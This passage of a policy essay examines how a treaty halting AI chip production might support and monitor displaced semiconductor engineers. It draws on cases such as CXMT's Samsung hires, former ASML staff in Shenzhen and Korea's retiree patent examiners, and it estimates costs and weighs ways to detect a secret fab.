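Hefei launched CXMT in 2016, seven years after Qimonda went bankrupt. A grant that supported Qimonda's engineers for a year or two would have run out long before CXMT existed to hire them. Permanent jobs elsewhere might have worked better, although CXMT could still have made a higher offer. Hiring the engineers was also mostly legal. Trade secret laws can punish someone who takes documents, but they do not usually stop an engineer from using general skill and experience in a new job.

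### Retired engineers in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that former ASML engineers built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen, China, by reverse-engineering the company's machines. This kind of machine prints circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML has never sold one to a customer in China. The report's main sources were two unnamed people with knowledge of the project.

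The team includes recently retired Chinese-born engineers and scientists from ASML. Recruiters wanted them because they had sensitive knowledge and fewer professional ties after leaving the company. One veteran received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus, then recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases. In a recruitment drive that began in 2019, China offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home.

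Engineers can move to Chinese employers instead of retiring. Two Chinese employees still at ASML in the Netherlands told Reuters that recruiters from Huawei had approached them since at least 2020. Lin Nan, who once headed ASML's light source technology, now leads a team at a Shanghai institute that filed eight patents on such light sources in 18 months.

Reuters's sources said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The prototype has produced extreme ultraviolet light since early 2025, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The team had particular trouble obtaining precise optics like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. In a later article on China's less advanced lithography tools, Reuters still described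 the prototype as years from production.

Part-time consulting might have kept a retired engineer who mostly missed the job, but a modest income would do little to counter a $420,000 bonus. Attachment to home discouraged Russian specialists from going to Tehran or Pyongyang, but it helped the recruiters for the job in Shenzhen, which may have been a chance for a Chinese-born engineer in the Netherlands to return.

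The laboratory is also part of a secret government program. Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while cameras record their work. A Dutch program for ASML retirees could reduce the supply of experienced foreign-trained staff, but it could not reach the engineers already working in China.

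### Higher pay at CXMT

South Korean prosecutors have built the most detailed record of chip engineers moving to a rival. In December 2025 they indicted ten people, including a former Samsung executive, over technology leaks to CXMT, a Chinese company. Digitimes reports that CXMT paid three to five times what Samsung did.

A former Samsung researcher, identified as Jeon, received about 2.9 billion won ($2 million) over six years, including signing money and stock options, according to Wccftech's *Former Samsung Engineer Gets 7 Years in Prison*. That is roughly $330,000 a year. Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026) reports that a Seoul court sentenced him to seven years in April 2026. The court counted his low pay at Samsung as a mitigating factor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison*. A day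 after Jeon's sentencing, another court gave a former Samsung manager, Kim, six years and four months in a retrial of a separate leak case.

Besides offering money, CXMT's recruiter looked for people who were having problems at Samsung and for retired experts who had gone into teaching, according to Diep Anh (2025) in *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*. Asia Economy's *Recent Leakage of Semiconductor Technology from China All D-RAM* describes Chinese companies offering high salaries to Korean experts with 20 to 30 years of experience, many of them in their fifties and sixties. Samsung and its Korean rival SK Hynix have responded by letting some senior experts work past the normal retirement age.

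These schemes could help experts who retire before they want to. They would do less for a mid-career researcher who resents his salary or his boss. Son and colleagues recommend long-term bonuses, company shares and a way for researchers to advance without becoming managers. They also want "second-career" jobs for experienced technicians at Korean universities, research institutes and suppliers.

CXMT appears to have gained a great deal. In September 2026, a former Samsung manager appealing a long prison sentence admitted for the first time that CXMT's process had been Samsung's, according to Chae's Korean-language article *100% Samsung's* (2026). His appeal gave him a reason to show remorse, but the admission also supported the prosecutors' case.

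Ten years of recruiting and state funding made CXMT a serious competitor but did not close the gap with its leading rivals. Its share of the DRAM market rose from about 1 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in the third quarter of 2026. However, it still trails in yields (the share of chips that work), equipment and high-bandwidth memory, according to *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (Chen 2026). Wang and colleagues estimate that one of its main products costs over 30 percent more to make per unit of memory than its leading rivals' versions.

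Court records probably exaggerate the role of theft, because a researcher who takes 12 pages of notes to a new employer leaves evidence for prosecutors, while a colleague who takes only experience to the same company may never appear in court.

### Taiwan and the mainland

Taiwan was once China's preferred source of foreign chip engineers, partly because the two share a language, according to Worldcrunch. The best-known recruit is Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director who later worked for Samsung and in 2017 became co-chief executive of SMIC, mainland China's largest contract chipmaker. Wang and colleagues say that CXMT still recruits constantly in Taiwan and offers attractive packages to the best equipment and process engineers.

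People like these already have good jobs, so a program for displaced specialists would not reach them. But a treaty could reduce demand for their skills, and recruiters might then need to offer much less to hire them.

Skills can also reach mainland China through a Taiwanese employer. Son and colleagues describe an employee of the American memory maker Micron in Taiwan who downloaded about 900 confidential documents just before resigning. Micron's secrets then went to UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker developing DRAM with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. UMC admitted stealing trade secrets and paid a $60 million fine, but an American court acquitted Fujian Jinhua. A rule against working in China would not have stopped an engineer from changing jobs within Taiwan.

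### Leaks from engineers who stayed

In the case over TSMC's 2-nanometer process, its most advanced, two of the people who supplied the secrets still worked at the company. Chen Li-ming had worked on improving yields at TSMC before he joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, makes chipmaking equipment, and TSMC is one of its main customers.

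Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that Chen repeatedly asked two former colleagues for confidential information between late 2023 and mid-2025. The material included secrets about the machines that etch circuits into 2-nanometer chips. Prosecutors said Chen wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its equipment and win more orders from TSMC.

TSMC noticed irregularities and reported them in July 2025. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and the two colleagues to three and two years. Another TSMC employee got six years. Investigators found TSMC secrets in the Taiwanese unit's cloud storage, including material on older processes. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometer technology had reached anyone else.

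Chen was trying to sell machines to the company whose secrets he took, and his former colleagues had secure jobs at one of the world's most successful manufacturers. Neither unemployment nor a foreign government's recruiting drive explains the case. It resembles the "moonlighting by modem" that worried people studying Soviet specialists, in that the insiders had access through their jobs. Limits on who can see sensitive data, and audits like the one that apparently caught Chen, would do more to prevent such cases than a job program.

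### Korea's patent examiners

In August 2022, South Korea's patent office announced that it would use retired private-sector researchers to examine patent applications, starting with chips, according to Asia Economy. The office wanted to decide on patents faster and hoped to keep retirees from taking technology to foreign companies. The program is the closest existing parallel to the ISTC in the chip industry, although Korea is paying its own specialists instead of another country's.

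The office first advertised 30 posts: six in lithography and deposition, six in etching and related work, six in materials, and 12 across design, packaging and displays (Jeong, *KIPO to Hire Retired Private Sector Experts as Patent Examiners*). The office had asked for more, and companies were disappointed when the government cut the number, according to Asia Economy's *Patent Examiners Severely Insufficient... Only 30 Hired Trapped in 'Small Government' Policy*.

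The posts are fixed-term and rank as grade 5 in a civil service that runs from grade 9 at the bottom to grade 1 at the top. Government pay at that level is very unlikely to match three to five times a Samsung salary, but the job does offer respectable work in the engineer's own field without a move abroad.

The first 30 recruits were between 41 and 60 years old and had worked with chips for nearly 24 years on average. The scheme was presented as a second career for retirees, but 90 percent of the recruits still had jobs in the field, according to Asia Economy's *Judged as a Valuable Opportunity*. Hiring them may be reasonable if they were about to leave anyway, since foreign recruiters look for the same people. But the office could also have been taking experienced staff from Korean companies that wanted to keep them.

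In an internal survey, some of the office's first recruits said they had considered jobs abroad, and officials concluded that the scheme had prevented a loss of talent. This is weak evidence, because the office was asking its own new employees about a danger it had hired them to prevent, and it didn't compare them with applicants it hadn't hired. The lack of such a comparison also made it hard to judge the ISTC.

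The effect on patent work is easier to measure. Asia Economy's *Patent Office Recruiting 39 'Semiconductor Veteran Retirees'* reports that the office completed 11,163 chip-related examinations in the first half of 2023, 15.4 percent more than a year earlier. The recruits were probably not responsible for the whole increase. They started work only in March, and in April the office brought its chip examiners together in a bureau of 167 people, according to KIPO's *Annual Report 2023*. Still, the country got useful work from the recruits even if none would ever have gone to a rival.

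One drawback of employing chip engineers as patent examiners to protect secrets is that they learn new ones. Applications normally stay confidential for 18 months, so an examiner can see what several companies are planning before their competitors do. An engineer who leaves when the fixed term ends could be more valuable to a foreign recruiter than before taking the job.

The scheme has grown, but mostly outside chips. Asia Economy reports that the office had hired 67 chip specialists and 38 people in another field by the end of 2024, and added 51 people in biotechnology, robotics and AI in February 2025. According to Asia IP, the office has since become a ministry and created a police division of 21 investigators who work only on technology leaks. Experts including former patent examiners support the investigators.

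Patent offices hired 67 chip examiners in two years, so they could absorb only a small fraction of the thousands of engineers who might lose their jobs if AI chip production stopped.

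## What would a program for chip engineers have to do, and what would it cost?

A program for chip engineers would have to support the people whose work a treaty banned or whose plants it closed, and keep in touch with them afterwards. By one rough estimate, a complete halt to AI chip production would displace 8,000 engineers. Supporting them at $150,000 each would cost $1.2 billion a year. Chipmaking countries could afford that, but the money would do little to stop a government from staffing a secret fab with its own engineers.

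### What treaty drafters have proposed

Article IX of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI covers specialists. Each member would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to the restricted fields, explains the limits and penalizes those who break them. The treaty's technical body could interview researchers, monitor their employment status and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations. Another version of the text, *Article IX*, also provides for monitoring researchers' "whereabouts".

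The article provides for penalties but not for pay. Only the commentary discusses payment. It cites the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring employment and as a sign that incentives could complement penalties for experts who lose their jobs because of the treaty. It also cites Project Overcast, the secret American program that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as an example of controlling researchers by paying them well. Overcast is an awkward model for a treaty between rivals because it gave one country skills that others wanted. If American companies hired engineers TSMC had laid off, China could reasonably suspect that the United States was preparing to leave the treaty.

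Article IX is mainly about AI researchers. Scher and colleagues note that governments could extend its monitoring to chip engineers at extra cost. They suggest that monitoring chip companies would be cheaper, because a small group of rogue engineers would have trouble building their own fab.

That makes sense for engineers who still work at those companies. But under Article VI of the draft, monitoring of a plant ends once the technical body has satisfactorily overseen its closure or conversion. Engineers who lost their jobs there might no longer work for any monitored company, just when foreign recruiters could hire them most easily. Governments that chose the cheaper method would still need a list of the engineers who had left.

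Few other proposals would keep track of individuals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds employment monitoring in only two, both from MIRI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 ways to check that countries are obeying limits on research. It includes some preventive measures, such as educating researchers about the rules, but not paying displaced specialists or finding them work.

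### How good a precedent is the ISTC?

The ISTC is a reasonable precedent for offering incentives, but a poor one for monitoring employment. NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* describes it as a "clearinghouse" for civilian projects. The center screened participants and checked the work it paid for, but it did not monitor specialists who never applied or what participants did for the rest of the year. If a scientist had left for a job in Tehran, the center's payment records would have shown that the scientist had stopped participating, but not why.

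To monitor employment, a chip program would need a register of people and a way to make them report job changes. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that extreme limits on personal liberty would be politically difficult in liberal countries. They also doubt that such controls would prove much, since a government could provide detailed records about one group of people while hiding another.

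Payment could make a register easier to accept. An engineer who took the money could agree in return to report new jobs, and one who valued privacy more could refuse. But the people who refused might include those with the best foreign offers.

### Weapons scientists and chip engineers compared

| | Soviet weapons scientists | Chip engineers under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | About $100 a month, often late | Tens of thousands of dollars a year or more |
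| Other work using the same skills | Little for bomb designers, more for biologists | Chips for phones, cars and ordinary servers |
| Employer | The state | Mostly private companies |
| People with crucial skills | 10,000 to 20,000, by the ISTC's estimate | Perhaps a few thousand |
| What else a buyer needs | Nuclear material, germ strains or missile parts | Machines that very few companies make |
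| Most likely cheat | A foreign buyer, or the host state in biology | A country outside the treaty, or a member with its own chip industry |

The difference in pay matters most for a program's design. The ISTC could transform a physicist's income with $20 a day, but a grant of that size would be too small to matter to a chip engineer. But most chip engineers would not need a grant, because other companies want their skills. A program could focus on the few whose skills no longer had a lawful use.

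Those people would be easier to find because they work for private companies. A chip company knows who worked on which process, and it has less reason than a weapons institute to hide this from its own government. It would still be reluctant to give the names to foreigners, who might use them to recruit.

Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that a few thousand people are crucial. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that "hundreds to thousands" of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. They think a country would find it very difficult to build state-of-the-art chip production without these experts.

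A single recruit is less valuable because chipmaking depends on machines. ASML is the only company selling the most advanced lithography machines, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. Anyone who hired a hundred TSMC engineers but had no machines would have very little use for them. Export controls on equipment can therefore provide some of the protection that grants had to provide in Russia.

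But the laboratory in Shenzhen hired former ASML engineers because China could not buy the machines. The people it would be most dangerous to lose might therefore work for equipment makers, not fabs. If a treaty restricted equipment sales, ASML could lay people off while every fab stayed open, and a program that covered only fab workers would leave them out.

The last row of the table matters because payments work much better against a foreign buyer than against a host state. In the 1990s the main fear was of buyers such as Iran, which needed Russian specialists because they had few of their own. Some countries outside a chip treaty would be in the same position. China already has thousands of engineers working on a domestic supply chain, and the United States has large chip companies of its own, so neither would need to hire displaced foreigners to break the treaty.

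### Ways to keep engineers employed

Keeping fabs open under inspection would prevent most of the job losses. Employers would keep paying the engineers, so no grants would be needed, and inspectors would know where the engineers were. Harack and colleagues also point out that the more money and skilled labor a country puts into chip production that others know about, the less it has left for secret production. Keeping fabs open is therefore the only employment measure that makes cheating harder for a host state.

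The effect would be modest in a country with a large chip industry, which could probably spare a few hundred engineers without anyone noticing. Open fabs would also let a government that left the treaty quickly resume making AI chips, and they would not help researchers whose work the technical body had banned.

Those researchers would be the best candidates for funded civilian research, and the treaty itself would create a need for some of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists hardware that inspectors would need but nobody has finished developing, including devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, and server cases that nobody can open unnoticed. Inspectors might need millions of sensors. People who have designed AI processors would be well suited to this work because they know the hardware the devices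 would have to monitor.

The same knowledge could help a government defeat the devices. Baker and colleagues think a government that wanted to tamper with them at the hardware level would probably need hardware security researchers, and an academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200. If a program taught several hundred chip designers how the monitoring worked, it would greatly increase the number of people who could help a government cheat. It would be safer to spend some of the money on research into chips that have nothing to do with AI.

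Production staff would mostly need retraining to make other chips. This would be fairly cheap, because the program could stop paying them once they had new jobs. Fully supporting 8,000 people for a year would cost $1.2 billion once, instead of every year. But retraining works only if other chipmakers are still hiring after the treaty takes effect.

Paid leave would be the fastest help to arrange. The company would keep an engineer on its payroll, with a ban on outside work, while both waited to see how much production the treaty allowed. But an engineer with a full salary and plenty of free time would be well placed to advise a foreign company by e-mail. Employers would also have to cut off access to confidential files.

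Leave could not last as long as the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might be needed for decades. Knowledge of today's best process normally loses value as companies develop better ones, but under a ban on better chips, that process might still be the best in the world ten years later. The danger from a displaced engineer could therefore fade more slowly than it does now.

Early pensions would suit engineers in their fifties and sixties who do not want to start again, but they have a similar problem, because recruiters for the Shenzhen laboratory looked for recent retirees. A monthly pension that stopped if a retired engineer worked for a country outside the treaty would give him some reason to refuse recruiters, which a lump sum would not. He could still decide that a $420,000 signing bonus was worth more.

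Some displaced engineers could become treaty inspectors. They know what a normal fab looks like, so they would be more likely than a diplomat to notice that a plant was using more wafers than it declared. One model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which, according to Scher, has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

There would be few of these jobs, however. If the treaty body placed ten inspectors in each of 50 plants, it would employ 500 people. Companies would also object to a former TSMC engineer inspecting a Samsung fab, and an inspector who later left could take several companies' secrets to a new employer, as Korea's patent examiners could. The treaty body could send processor specialists to inspect memory plants, but they would be worse at spotting anything unusual.

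The most sensible plan would keep the fabs open if inspectors can monitor them, support other displaced staff for a year or two while they retrain, and offer long contracts only to the small group whose field the treaty bans. This group would need the most money per person, and someone would have to decide who belonged to it.

### Who would pay, and who would choose?

Foreign governments paid for the ISTC because Russia could not. According to the ISTC's report for 2019, the United States had provided about half of the center's $1.39 billion since 1994, and the European Union more than a quarter. Most countries with advanced chip engineers are rich enough to support their own. They would also have a stronger motive to do so than foreign donors, because they would not want to lose these engineers to a competitor.

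The cost would fall unevenly, however, if each government paid for its own engineers. Taiwan could have the most displaced production staff, but every country would benefit from the treaty, so a common fund would be fairer. Taiwan would also be in an awkward political position, because China does not recognize it as a state and would help lead the treaty's governing council.

A levy on AI chips could supply the fund. Deloitte forecasts fewer than 20 million AI chips for 2026, so raising $1.2 billion would take a little over $60 a chip, a small addition to prices that are often tens of thousands of dollars. But a halt in production would end the levy just when the most engineers needed support, so governments would have to start collecting it beforehand.

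Choosing the participants would be harder. At the ISTC, the host state decided which proposals foreigners saw, which let it keep its most sensitive teams out of reach. A chip company with the same power might nominate people it wanted to let go anyway, or get the fund to pay for staff it had always meant to keep. A government planning a secret fab could leave its best engineers off the list.

One way to limit this would be to base eligibility on the treaty body's decisions. When it banned a line of research, everyone who had worked in that field for, say, two of the previous five years would qualify, and payroll records would show who they were. Employers could then add names but not remove them. The body would also know roughly what each ban would cost before imposing it.

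Such a rule would leave out technicians who have important skills but whose work remains legal. North Korea recruited people from across a missile bureau's production line, so a list of well-known researchers would be too narrow. Individuals could apply directly, and reviewers from several countries could judge whether a secret fab would need their skills. The program would also need a test for when to stop paying them, which IPP never had.

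### What it would cost

The $150,000 per engineer is an assumption, and it has to cover salary, benefits and administration. CXMT paid one former Samsung researcher roughly $330,000 a year. If that was three to five times his old salary, he had been earning between $66,000 and $110,000. A program with $150,000 per engineer could roughly replace that income and cover its own costs. That is probably too little for a senior chip designer in California.

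Supporting 1,000 crucial specialists would cost $150 million a year, while supporting 8,000 people would cost $1.2 billion. The larger figure covers only one manufacturer. If we use TSMC's current headcount and add a similar guess for Nvidia, a halt would displace about 20,600 people, and supporting them would cost about $3.1 billion a year.

Most of the engineers would presumably find other work. If half of the people in the program left each year, the total cost of supporting 8,000 engineers would stay below $2.4 billion however long the treaty lasted ($1.2 billion in the first year, $600 million in the second and so on). If nobody left, the program would cost $24 billion over 20 years. The time people spend in the program therefore affects the cost far more than the exact salary does.

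The ISTC was much cheaper. An ISTC fact sheet lists $569.4 million in research grants to more than 76,000 scientists by December 2017, or about $7,500 each over the whole program. The National Research Council's *Appendix E.2* (2013) gives project spending of more than $860 million for about 74,000 participants, or about $11,600 each. The number of people is also uncertain, because the ISTC's governing board had already put it at about 90,000 in December 2009.

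On these figures, supporting one chip engineer for a year would cost 13 to 20 times what the ISTC spent on a scientist over all the years he took part. The ISTC paid for only part of each scientist's time, so comparing full-time pay is fairer. A Russian specialist working full time at the center's daily rate would have cost about $4,700 a year, and a chip engineer would cost about 32 times as much. All the money the ISTC received from 1994 to 2019 would support 8,000 chip engineers for about 14 months.

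The program would still be small by industry standards. TSMC alone spent roughly $8 billion on research and development in 2025, so cost is a weak argument against supporting displaced engineers. A better objection is that much of the money would go to people who would never have worked for a country of concern. Paying only the 1,000 crucial specialists would reduce the waste, but they would know how valuable they were and might demand more, as some of South Africa's bomb makers did.

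A program could match CXMT's reported offer of $330,000 a year for each of 1,000 people at a cost of $330 million a year. That might keep some engineers who care mostly about money. But it would also encourage others to claim they had foreign offers, and a buyer with a state budget could offer more.

### Learning of a secret fab from its staff

A government that built a secret fab would probably staff it with engineers who had never lost their jobs. A program that pays displaced engineers would not cover them, so other countries would have to find the fab.

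Scher and Thiergart judged that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and that international rules with whistleblower programs might be enough to detect one. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret fab could not make frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex to hide, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years.

They are less confident about the longer term. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with fewer chips, a smaller and simpler fab might be enough. Many more engineers would then have the skills to run one, and a program for 1,000 crucial specialists would be much too narrow. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten argue, a secret fab would be easier to find than a hidden data center that could break the same limit. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to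 the companies that owned them. A government that wanted to cheat soon would probably do better to hide some of the 4.5 million untraced chips than to make new ones.

People who work on a secret fab could still reveal it. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, count whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work as three of six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement. They consider the first two relatively simple and say they have ample precedent, but find it unclear how well they would work. The success of whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, while the success of interviews depends on how well those people can lie.

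Harack and colleagues are more skeptical of whistleblower programs. They assume these programs can help in relatively open settings, such as university research in open societies, but not in secret government projects. A government can hide the work from anyone inspectors might meet, choose loyal staff and threaten their families.

The Soviet biological weapons program supports the skeptics. Biopreparat had about 9,000 scientists and engineers and operated for 16 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected. If staff at a secret fab defected at that rate (one in 9,000 over 16 years), a fab with 2,000 employees would have only about a 20 percent chance of producing a defector in that time. If one in 1,000 were willing to defect, the chance would be about 86 percent. Both figures assume that people decide independently, which overstates the chance of a defection, because a government that watches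 its staff closely discourages all of them at once. Still, the difference between the two figures suggests that protection for whistleblowers could matter a great deal even if very few people ever used it.

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to uncover covert projects, and suggests offering them rewards and their families asylum. He cites an American program that has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who report financial crimes, giving them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected. That averages roughly $130 million a year, a little less than supporting 1,000 chip engineers would cost, but the rewards go only to people whose information proves useful. A government running a secret fab is unlikely to pay a fine, so a treaty would need its own reward fund. Scher and colleagues also warn that governments may see such rewards as paying their citizens to defect.

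Scher also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a covert project. These would cost little and could make displaced engineers suspicious of real recruiters. But engineers would soon stop trusting a program that tried to trap them while also helping them.

Whether interviews work at all could depend on the rules for holding them. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to hold them in neutral places, with guarantees of safety. The MIRI draft would let the researcher's home state oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, but an engineer from a secret fab is very unlikely to mention the fab in front of an official from the government that built it.

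Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office that the inspecting side controls, and that all visits last the same amount of time so that an employer cannot tell who reported something. They acknowledge that a company as large as TSMC could not send everyone.

A payment program could give displaced engineers a reason for such visits. Each recipient would come once a year to confirm their job and address, and could speak privately while there. Engineers whom a covert project had tried to hire might then report the attempt. The program would miss engineers who went straight from a declared fab to a secret one, because their government would never have put them forward for it.
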